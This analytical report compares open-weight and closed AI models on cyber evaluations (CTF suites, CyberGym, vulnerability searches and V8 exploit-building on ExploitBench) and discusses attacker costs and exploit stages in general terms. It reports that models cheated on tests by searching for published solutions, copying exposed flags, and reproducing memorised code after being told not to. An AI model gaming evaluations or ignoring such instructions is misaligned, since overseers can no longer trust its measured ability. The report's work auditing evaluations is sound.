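AISI says GLM-5.2's match holds at all four difficulty levels, but the expert level has only eight tasks. A model that always solves three of them would score 37.5%, and one that always solves five would score 62.5%, so a difference of two tasks changes the score by 25 points. If the eight tasks were a random sample of expert-level problems, a model that always solved four and never the other four could have a true success rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. More attempts would not narrow this range much, because they would only measure performance on the same eight tasks more precisely. The same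 calculation for a model that solves half of all 70 tasks gives a margin of about 12 points either way, so the overall match is stronger evidence than the match at expert level.

AISI has also tested closed models on a larger set of expert tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. All four rates are consistent with 105 attempts per model, or five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If AISI ran the test that way, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by only three attempts, which is no real difference, while Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.7 by 21 attempts. AISI cautions that although open models have caught up with the February models, this does not predict whether they will repeat the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

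The open models were much cheaper. To compare costs, AISI looked only at tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Closed model, cost per task | Open model, cost per task | Open model's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 40% |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 2% |

AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs could differ. It doesn't say whether the cost per task covers one attempt or all five, which makes the shares safer to use than the dollar amounts.

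The figures also leave out every task that either model failed even once. On harder tasks, an attacker pays for failed attempts too. If V4 Pro solved a task one time in ten and each attempt cost $0.28, a success would cost $2.80 on average. The true figure would probably be higher, because failed attempts tend to run until the budget is gone. That may still be cheap compared with Opus 4.5, but low prices don't help on tasks that V4 Pro can never solve.

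### Kimi K3 on Atomic Tasks

UK AISI and CAISI did not include a CTF suite in their joint July assessment of Kimi K3. The way they had to host the model limited them to selected tests. The closest substitute is Atomic Tasks, Irregular's suite of short technical problems with a clear end point.

According to Irregular, Kimi K3 did well on the suite and solved several challenges, including some on cryptographic attacks, forged certificates, browser exploitation and memory corruption. The model was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. It adapted public exploit techniques to restricted environments, built its own tools, and checked that each stage had worked before moving on.

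Irregular doesn't report a success rate or the number of tasks. Its account is useful evidence that Kimi K3 has these skills, but it isn't enough to measure how far the model is ahead of GLM-5.2 or behind any closed model on short tasks.

### Getting the flag without the intended skill

Besides looking up a published solution, a model may recall the flag from its training data or find it in a file that the evaluator left accessible. Two 2026 studies examined records of individual attempts to find out how often models took such shortcuts.

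Kouremetis and colleagues at the US company Dreadnode gave 22 models one attempt at each of the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks under three sets of instructions. The first set didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag or a solution online. The third listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Every model had web search throughout, and a run ended after 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

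The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each record and used a program to search for suspicious patterns. Sonnet then reconsidered the cases where it and the program disagreed, and a human reviewer decided the remaining cases. Searching for a challenge by name together with the word "writeup" counted as cheating even if the search found nothing, but looking up a general technique did not.

With no rule against cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Of the 210 correct flags, 78 (37%) came from runs that involved cheating. Almost all of the cheating was web search. In one run, Opus 4.8 spent about 37 messages analysing a program, decided the task was complex, searched for the challenge, and copied the flag from the organisers' published solution.

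Telling the models not to cheat greatly reduced cheating. Only 30 correct flags involved cheating under the simple rule and 11 under the strict one. Kouremetis and colleagues count a correct flag as a "solve" only if the run shows no sign of cheating. The average solve rate was 26% with no rule, 36% with the simple rule and 34% with the strict one. It probably rose because some models could solve tasks whose answers they had been looking up, and did so once they were told not to cheat.

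The table gives the number of tasks out of 23 for some of the models.

| Model | Weights | Correct flags, no rule | Clean solves, no rule | Clean solves, simple rule | Clean solves, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 12 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 7 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
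| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

Subtracting the cheated flags from an ordinary score can understate a model's ability. When a model looks up an answer early, the run doesn't show whether it could have found the answer itself. With no rule, subtraction would leave Opus 4.8 with 8 solves, one fewer than GLM-5.1, but with the simple rule it solved 20 tasks cleanly. The two columns with rules are therefore a better guide to ability.

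In those columns, GLM-5.1, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.2, is close to Opus 4.6. This fits what the government institutes found for GLM-5.2. V4 Pro is well behind GPT-5.5. Smaller differences mean little because each model tried each task only once under each set of instructions. The team estimates that two runs of the same model could differ by about four tasks by chance.

Closed models cheated somewhat more often than open-weight models, in 56 of their 143 correct runs without a rule (39%) compared with 22 of 67 (33%). These figures follow the study's classification, which counts nine models as open-weight, including Alibaba's Qwen Max models, although Alibaba has usually kept the weights of its Max models private. Without Alibaba's models, the open-weight share is 9 of 34 (26%). These differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that open models owe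 their CTF scores to cheating more than closed models do.

Earlier audits found much less cheating on Cybench. CAISI found it in about 0.3% of its logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues counted more kinds of behaviour, including failed attempts to cheat, and their first condition had no instruction against cheating. They also counted a flag as cheated whenever the run showed signs of cheating, even if the model might have succeeded anyway. The 37% figure is therefore probably too high for tests that block internet access or forbid looking up solutions. The audit may also be biased because Sonnet 4.6 was both the main judge and one of the models tested, and it had the second-lowest rate of attempted cheating. The pattern search and human review reduce this risk but may not remove it.

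The study criticises Anthropic for reporting near-perfect Cybench scores for Opus 4.6 without saying that it had checked for cheating. The criticism is reasonable, but much of the score is probably genuine. Opus 4.6 cleanly solved 17 of the 23 tasks in one attempt under the strict rule, while Anthropic allowed up to 30 attempts per task.

### Where the flags came from

Milner and colleagues asked the broader question of whether the record of a run showed the model carrying out an attack before the flag appeared. They tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max alongside three closed models (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 240 challenges from Cybench and three other CTF suites. Claude and GPT models labelled each step of each run, and security researchers checked a 10% sample. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the labels for genuine solves and 86.7% of the labels for flags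 without a demonstrated attack.

The models recovered 1,056 flags in 1,435 attempts. Milner and colleagues sorted them as follows:

- In 72.9% of cases, the model had carried out an attack on the target.
- In 10.9%, it had worked out the flag by reasoning, and a human reviewer confirmed this. Some puzzles can be solved on paper, so these may well show real skill.
- In the remaining 16.2%, or about 171 flags, neither kind of evidence was present.

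Few of those 171 cases involved cheating. In 151, the flag was exposed somewhere the model could read it, and 17 involved memory or an outside source. A model that reads an exposed flag may not be breaking any rule, because the flaw can be in the task. Whether or not it broke a rule, the model receives credit for an attack it did not carry out.

The share of flags lacking support ranged from 8.6% in CTFTiny, which several members of the team had helped to create, to 31% in Cybench. All six models tested by Milner's team got the flag for robust-cbc, a cryptography task in Cybench, without the intended attack. None of the 22 models in the Dreadnode study solved it cleanly under any instructions, so a score that includes this task measures something other than cryptography.

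Some of the shortcuts may have come from faults in the test setup. In a run on another Cybench task, Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server and found the flag in the organisers' public files. In a run from a different suite, V4 Pro could not download the program it was meant to examine, called the challenge "well-known", and produced the correct flag from its own reasoning. Working servers would probably have reduced the number of unsupported flags, though it's hard to say by how much.

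Memory can also help a model on tests that aren't CTFs. According to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reconstructed code from memory, and that this code contributed to about 80% of the successful vulnerability-finding runs Irregular examined. Blocking internet access doesn't prevent this, so evaluators also need unpublished challenges.

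Counting only flags with a demonstrated attack lowered every model's score in the Milner study by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points. The choice of suite explained far more of the variation than the choice of model, so the correction did not clearly favour open or closed models, though it did change the order of models with similar scores. The study's raw scores are also a poor way to rank open against closed models because it stopped each attempt after $3 of model costs, a much tighter limit for Opus 4.8 than for V4 Pro.

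If shortcuts had a similar effect on CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 would still lead GLM-5.2 after correction, because its lead is 31 points and the corrections for different models varied by only about 5 points. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are only 7 points apart, so shortcuts could have created that difference or hidden a larger one.

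## Results on finding vulnerabilities

GLM-5.3 matches the strongest closed models on CyberGym, a benchmark that Anthropic, Z.ai and Moonshot AI have used to report how well their models find software flaws. But in the version they report, the model starts with a description of the flaw. There is much less evidence on whether open models can find flaws without being told about them, and most of it comes from companies with a product to sell.

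### Four tasks behind one phrase

"Finding vulnerabilities" can mean any of four tasks, and press reports often present success at one as success at another.

| Task | What the model starts with | What it has to do | What it can skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a snippet | A short piece of code, such as one function | Say whether the code is flawed | Searching the rest of the program |
| Reproducing a described flaw | A whole codebase and a description of the flaw | Write an input that triggers it | Working out that a flaw exists, and often roughly where |
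| Searching a codebase | A whole codebase | Locate a flaw nobody has described | Nothing, although a test may count unproven suspicions |
| Confirming a report | A suspected flaw | Show that it is real and not already known | The original search |

Building an exploit is a further step after all four.

### How CyberGym works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks. The median codebase has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines. In the standard setting, the model receives the source code from before the fix, a runnable copy of the program, and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words. It has to write a proof of concept, here meaning an input that triggers the flaw. It can submit an input, read the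 error output and try again.

CyberGym compiles every program with sanitizers, which are built-in checks that crash the program when it misuses memory. An input succeeds only if it crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. If it crashes both, the attempt fails, because either the model triggered a different flaw or the patch was incomplete. This test is hard to cheat, but it limits the benchmark to flaws that a sanitizer can detect, mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs, and excludes others such as faulty login checks and weak cryptography.

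Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. The CyberGym benchmark has four levels, each giving the model more information than the last. The article *GLM-5.3*, by the technology company noze, lists results at each level for an older model, GPT-4.1. It solved 3.5% of tasks with only the code, 9.4% with a description of the vulnerability added, 13.1% when it also saw where the program crashed, and 17.1% when it also saw the patch. Developers usually report results for the second of these settings, which CyberGym calls Level 1.

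The best score in the 2025 paper was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. Z.ai's models have improved quickly since then. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, GLM-4.7 scored 23.5%, GLM-5 43.2% and GLM-5.1 68.7%, all in runs Z.ai submitted.

### GLM-5.3's score of 84.5%

Z.ai published the following scores in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. The last column converts them into approximate numbers of tasks.

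| Model | Developer | CyberGym score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 84.5% | 1,273 |
| Fable 5 "w/ fallback" | Anthropic | 83.8% | 1,263 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.6% | 1,260 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | DeepSeek | 83.3% | 1,255 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 80.0% | 1,206 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 78.1% | 1,177 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 77.2% | 1,163 |

The top four models are effectively tied. GLM-5.3 leads the best closed model in the table by about ten tasks, but it tried each task only once, and its score has a standard error of about 14 tasks. GLM-5.3 is also level with the developers' earlier figure for Claude Mythos Preview (83%), which Anthropic withheld from general release in April. Both GLM models are well ahead of the earlier figure for Opus 4.6 (66%).

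It isn't clear which Anthropic model scored 83.8%. Baptista and Chen (Reuters) and KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* attribute the figure to Mythos 5, which Anthropic has released only with restricted access. Z.ai's card attributes it to Fable 5 with a fallback. If the fallback passed some tasks to a weaker model, the score would understate what Anthropic's best model can do.

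Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, at maximum reasoning effort and with no time limit. It gave the model no web tools, allowed downloads only from a short list of sites, and deleted the Git data (the record of past changes to the code), which might have contained the fix. These precautions are sensible, but the card describes the CyberGym conditions for GLM-5.3 only, so conditions for the other models may have differed. Wang and colleagues had stopped each attempt after 100 steps, so some of the rise since 2025 comes from longer runs.

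Baptista and Chen noted on launch day that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results. Four days later, noze found no entry for GLM-5.3 on the CyberGym leaderboard. NSFOCUS, a security company, has since run all 1,507 tasks with the model and reports a score of 95.02%. NSFOCUS contributed to Z.ai's register of vulnerabilities and was testing its own product, so this isn't independent confirmation. It also used a very different harness, which provides a debugger, fuzzing tools and written guidance on reproducing flaws, allows up to four and a half hours per task, and checks that a crash matches the description before submitting it.

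GLM-5.2 scored 93.63% in NSFOCUS's tests with the same system. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are 7.3 points apart in Z.ai's tests but 1.4 points apart in NSFOCUS's. If NSFOCUS's figures are right, an attacker using GLM-5.2 with good tools can reproduce more flaws than one using GLM-5.3 in a general-purpose harness. CyberGym would then also have little room to distinguish future models, since GLM-5.3 failed only 75 tasks.

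### What remembered code does to a score

Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular then reviewed transcripts with the help of an AI agent and found that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

A high score on finding flaws planted in existing code can overstate how well a model would find new ones. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered copy, which is much easier than recognising a flaw in unfamiliar code. This doesn't work on a flaw that nobody has noticed, because the version the model remembers contains the same flaw.

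In some of the runs behind the 80% figure, the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so the figure does not make all those successes worthless. Using memory also broke no rule in these tests. The headline's "cheated" fits a separate set of tests, in which Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on memorised code, so its finding is no reason to discount the results of open models alone.

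CyberGym probably has the same problem, because a model that has memorized the fixed version of a program can use it to help locate the flaw. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared four models' success rates on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference for any of them. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, but this gap could be due to chance because only 142 flaws were newer. The most recent flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so models released in mid-2026 may have been trained on the fixes to all 1,507 flaws, which would make this comparison impossible for them.

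CAISI found a similar pattern outside security. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI wrote and kept out of training data.

A model that has memorised the fix for a flaw in open-source software can help someone attack the many organisations that run old versions long after the fix is available. Memorisation helps much less with private code or with flaws that nobody has found yet.

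### Small models and the flaws Anthropic showcased

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the security company AISLE tested whether cheaper models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had presented as evidence of the model's ability. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested detected the FreeBSD flaw for which Mythos Preview had written a complete exploit, including one model with 3.6 billion active parameters that costs $0.11 per million tokens. A slightly larger open model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug. AISLE also reports that no model was best at every task, and that small open models beat most of the leading closed ones on a basic test of security reasoning.

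Sceptics used these results to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated. But AISLE gave the models the relevant code, which removed most of the search. A 50-line function is about 1/7,700 of the median CyberGym codebase. The post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the prompts described the vulnerability to look for and hinted at the type of bug. Mythos Preview had found the flaws without being told about them.

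The models also raised many false alarms. A participant in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that they flagged the flawed function in all 18 cases, but also wrongly flagged the fixed version in 12 of 18.

If a model with these error rates checked a program with 1,000 functions, ten of them flawed, it would flag all ten and about 660 of the 990 sound ones, so only about 1.5% of its warnings would be correct. The real figure would probably be higher, because a patched function looks almost identical to the flawed one and is harder to clear than ordinary code. Even so, flagging most functions is not evidence that a model can tell flawed ones from sound ones.

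AISLE argued that other parts of a larger system could do the searching and filtering, and it later built such a system, called nano-analyzer. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes how the tool scans an entire codebase without a hint about where to look. The company says the tool detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even with a model as small as the one in its first experiment. The tool also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. The new bugs are better evidence than the rediscovery, because AISLE could not have tuned its tool to find them. They suggest that small models can do useful searching inside a well-designed system. However, AISLE would need to report how many false leads people checked for each confirmed bug before anyone could compare the cost with that of a stronger model.

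### Searching a codebase without a description

Semgrep, which sells software that scans code for flaws, tested models on a type of web vulnerability called an insecure direct object reference. A site with this flaw doesn't check who owns a record, so a user can reach someone else's records by changing an identifier, such as an account number. The flaw doesn't crash the program, so a sanitizer can't detect it. Semgrep instead compared each model's reports with a list of known cases.

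Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 an F1 score of 39%, compared with 32% for Claude Code running Opus 4.8. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's reports that are correct) and recall (the share of the real flaws that the model reports), so it is low if either is low.

Two models can have the same F1 score on a program with ten real flaws and still suit different users. If one model makes ten reports and four are correct, its precision, recall and F1 are all 40%. If the other makes 20 reports and six are correct, its precision is 30% and its recall is 60%, but its F1 is also 40%. The second model finds two more flaws, but someone has to dismiss 14 false reports instead of six. An attacker who can easily test each report may prefer the second model, while a company with a small security team may prefer the first.

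GLM-5.2 did well for its price, at roughly $0.17 per flaw found. Its F1 of 39% is still low, and a seven-point lead over Opus 4.8 on one type of flaw doesn't show that it is better at finding vulnerabilities in general. Semgrep's own product scored between 53% and 61%, which the company attributes in large part to its purpose-built harness. Semgrep benefits from that comparison, but it fits the NSFOCUS results, in which the harness also mattered more than the choice between two models.

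Semgrep ran GLM-5.3 on its vulnerability benchmark the day Z.ai announced the model. Semgrep judged the results comparable to those of Opus 4.8 at a fraction of the cost (*GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, 2026). It also checked whether models were getting answers without analysing the code. *Grounded or Gamed?* concludes that none of the audited models were, although the check used only one code repository.

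An attacker can also use several models together. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* compared a Claude model with GLM-5 and two smaller open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, on two codebases. Each found different kinds of flaws, and together they found far more than any one alone. GLM-5 was best at tracing how data moves through a program, while Claude was best at reasoning about the overall design. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in CyberGym, where the best model in their main comparison solved 17.9% of the tasks and all the models together solved 27.2%. Individual scores therefore understate the ability available to anyone who can run several open models cheaply.

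Irregular found that GLM-5.2 did better on short technical tasks than on open-ended research against real targets. A newer benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), may eventually measure this more precisely. It combines finding a vulnerability, writing a proof of concept and patching the flaw in one test, using 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

### From a suspected flaw to a confirmed one

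A crash or warning is only a possible vulnerability until someone checks it. In the 2025 CyberGym experiments, the models' inputs caused 759 crashes in programs whose developers had already fixed the targeted flaw. Only 35 of those inputs still crashed the latest versions. After analysing these by hand and removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues confirmed nine previously unknown flaws (ten, according to the paper's introduction). The flaws had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days.

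noze calculates from this that people had to sort through about 84 crashes for every new flaw. That is too pessimistic as an estimate of the work in a real search. The models were trying to reproduce old flaws in old software, and 724 of the 759 inputs no longer crashed the current version, which a computer can check without human help. Wang's team also ran a separate search, in which it gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the current code of 431 projects and no descriptions. The two models caused 72 crashes, which led to 25 new flaws, or about one for every three crashes. Both are closed models, and GPT-5 found 22 of the 25.

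The largest claim for open models comes from Z.ai, which opened a public register of vulnerabilities in projects such as the Linux kernel when it announced GLM-5.3. On 18 August, noze counted 2,436 findings on the register, in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 of them, about 2%, were public. The rest were under embargo, which is normal while maintainers prepare fixes but prevents outsiders from checking the findings. Some of the 53 may also be unconfirmed, because a public entry doesn't prove that a maintainer agreed with it.

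Press accounts disagree about the severity of 1,097 of the findings. SC Magazine UK calls them "medium-to-high", and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* attributes the same description to Z.ai's launch post. But noze read the register and reports that the 1,097 are the findings graded critical or high, and Axios describes more than 1,000 findings as "critical and high". The register is the better source for its own grades, so "medium-to-high" is probably a loose description of the same findings. The grades remain claims by Z.ai and its partners until maintainers assess the flaws.

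SemiAnalysis also repeats Z.ai's statement that the flaws had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years. That is surprisingly long for such a large and varied set, and nobody outside the programme can check the figure during the embargo.

Some reports wrongly credit GLM-5.3 alone for the total. Axios attributes the findings to Z.ai's GLM models generally. According to noze's figures, four outside teams submitted 2,106 of the findings, or 86%. The security company Clouditera submitted 1,364, and the rest came from NSFOCUS and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities. How many flaws a model found on its own depends on how much of the work these specialists did, such as choosing targets and discarding false reports. noze concludes that the total measures the output of a disclosure programme rather than the ability of a model.

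At least some of the discoveries are genuine. The vulnerability database GCVE lists two public advisories that credit Tsinghua researchers "using GLM-5.1 from Z.ai", an open-weight model two versions older than GLM-5.3.

Anthropic runs a similar programme with its closed models. Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that by 2 November it had told maintainers about 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, after outside security firms had helped to check them. It knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. A patch is good evidence that the maintainers accepted the report, so Anthropic has far more confirmed results than the 53 public entries on Z.ai's register in August. But Anthropic's count is more than two months newer, and the embargoed findings on Z.ai's register may well include many real flaws.

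## Results on turning vulnerabilities into working exploits

GLM-5.3 appears to be the first open-weight model to build complete exploits in published tests on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and Kimi K3, released one month earlier, built none on the same benchmark. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 did nearly as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April. Other results suggest that the best closed models still finish exploits considerably more often.

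### Why a crash is easier than an exploit

CyberGym counts an attempt as successful once the model's input crashes the flawed program. A crash proves that the program mishandles memory, but usually it only stops the program. To build an exploit, the attacker has to use the memory error to control first chosen pieces of memory and then what the program does next. Modern software has defences against each step. For example, it places its data at unpredictable addresses every time it starts, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address will probably fail on the next run.

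*ExploitGym* (2026) introduces a benchmark for turning vulnerabilities into working exploits and argues that earlier security tests mostly required reasoning about source code. Building an exploit also requires working out precisely what the running program does at a low level.

Lee and Brumley (2026) recorded in *ExploitBench* how many turns each stage took, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call. On the flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it typically gained limited control of V8's memory within 60 turns. It finished the exploit between turns 110 and 200.

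### The ladder in ExploitBench

ExploitBench's 41 tasks use only V8 flaws reported in 2024 or later. The model receives a vulnerable build, the fix, V8's source code and a short description of the flaw, but not an input that triggers it. It has 300 turns and can submit any number of attempts for grading.

V8's normal defences stay on, including the heap sandbox, which confines a compromised engine to its own region of memory. These targets are hard for people to exploit too. For each flaw, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit against the V8 version then in use.

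Lee and Brumley arranged 16 capabilities in five stages. The table gives their May 2026 results for four models, showing how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage. The counts include anything a model achieved in any of three runs.

| Stage | Capabilities | Mythos Preview (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | GLM-5.1 (open) | Kimi K2.6 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
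| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Gain control of memory inside the heap sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Gain control of memory outside it | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Take control of what the program runs | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lower capability in the last stage is control-flow hijack, which means choosing where the program continues, and the higher is arbitrary code execution. Mythos Preview achieved both on 18 flaws, while GPT-5.5 achieved only the hijack, on one flaw.

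The grader runs the submitted code on an untouched copy of V8 and checks the effect, so a model can't earn credit just by claiming success. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for instance, the grader hides a random number and checks whether the exploit retrieves it. The exploit has to pass three rounds with different values, which rules out most lucky guesses and denies credit to unreliable exploits.

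The open models in this first comparison could often trigger a flaw but rarely got further. Their runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, so the turn limit alone does not explain this. Most of the closed models did not get much further. GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one flaw, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own programming tool. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never escaped the heap sandbox in the main test. In May, the large gap was between Mythos Preview and every other model, open or closed.

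Mythos Preview also cost more, averaging $204 per run compared with $6.49 for GLM-5.1. Spending the same amount on more GLM-5.1 runs might have helped on flaws where it occasionally succeeded, but it never succeeded at the top two stages.

Models with similar scores on the benchmark can have stopped at very different stages. Under the rule in *exploitbench eval*, an implementation published on GitHub, a task earns 16 points if the model achieves arbitrary code execution and otherwise one point per capability. A model that earned only the five points from the first two stages on every task would score 5/16, or 31%. A model that fully exploited 13 of the 41 flaws and earned no points on the rest would score 32%, although it would be far more useful to an attacker.

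### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 built no complete exploits

In July, UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24% and Kimi K3 at 32%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and neither open model achieved it on any.

Kimi K3's score averages about five capabilities per task, which would fit a model that triggers most flaws but gains little control afterwards. The leading US models got nearly two-thirds of their roughly 500 points (20 × 16 = 320) from complete exploits, where they achieved code execution.

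Kimi K3's failure on all 41 tasks doesn't prove that it can never build such an exploit. If the tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 9%. Even at that rate, it would be far behind models that succeed on about half.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may do better on general tests than on cyber ones because of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of exploit building. The gap between Kimi K3's general and cyber results is weak evidence for the accusation, though, because strong closed models such as Opus 4.7 had also failed to build any complete exploits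 in Lee and Brumley's tests two months earlier.

### GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August with an ExploitBench score of 54.4%. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* compares this with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai reported that during post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, cyber ability grew faster than the company had expected. According to *GLM-5.3*, the gains were largest in the later stages of an attack.

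Two government bodies have since tested the released model. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its evaluation on 30 October. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes Japan AISI's results and quotes CAISI's score in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

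| Model | Evaluator | Points per task, out of 16 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models, average | UK AISI and CAISI | 12.2 | 76.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, best of three runs | about 9.8 | about 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, pooled runs | 8.7 | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan AISI, one run | 8.34 | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Japan AISI, one run | 5.22 | 32.6% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 5.2 | 32.2% |
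| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI | 3.9 | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Japan AISI, one run | 3.37 | 21.0% |

Results from CAISI and Japan AISI support Z.ai's figure for its own model. CAISI's score was higher and Japan AISI's slightly lower, roughly as expected, since CAISI counts the best of three runs and Japan AISI allows only one. The 15-point gap between CAISI's figure and the US average understates how far GLM-5.3 trailed the frontier by September, because the average dates from July and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100%.

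Japan AISI found that GLM-5.3 reached the top stage on eight tasks, achieving arbitrary code execution on seven and control-flow hijack on the eighth. Opus 4.8 reached the top stage once and GLM-5.2 never did. GLM-5.3 gained at least some control of memory on 31 tasks, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8 and 5 for GLM-5.2.

Only about a third of GLM-5.3's points in this test came from complete exploits (7 × 16 = 112 of about 342). The leading US models earned nearly twice that share of their points from complete exploits, so GLM-5.3 is closer to them in overall score than in number of complete exploits. Some of the difference may come from Japan AISI's limit of one run per task.

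### A harness fault nearly hid the result

Japan AISI first measured Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 0.61 points out of 16 for building exploits, well below the 2.80 it had measured for the older GLM-5.2. This score may not reflect the newer model's ability, because the evaluators found in the run records that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. The records contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of its turns.

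Japan AISI then changed three harness settings at once to explicitly switch on the model's reasoning mode and pass its earlier reasoning back to it. Submissions rose from 19 to 181, and the average score rose to 8.34. The same changes raised GLM-5.2's average score only from 2.80 to 3.37. Japan AISI could not tell how much each setting had contributed.

This is a good reason to distrust a surprisingly low score for any new open model, particularly if the evaluator hasn't checked the run records. The harness also affects closed models' results. Lee and Brumley tested a version of ExploitBench that sent models reminders during a run. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8, down from 16.

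Opus 4.8's score of 5.22 comes from Japan AISI's earlier evaluation, so part of GLM-5.3's lead over it could reflect the improved settings. That evaluation, published on 2 October, concluded from GLM-5.2's results that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open models only to a limited extent. This was reasonable for GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for about a month, so the conclusion was out of date for open models as a group.

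Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours of running time. The model achieved code execution on seven tasks, so each success cost about $97 including the failures, an amount most attackers could afford.

日本時事新聞 reports several cautions from Japan AISI:

- The tests ran V8 on its own, while a real browser adds further defences, including a separate sandbox around the process that runs V8. Taking over V8 in this environment doesn't give an attacker control of someone's computer.
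- Every flaw was already public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen analyses or even exploits during training.
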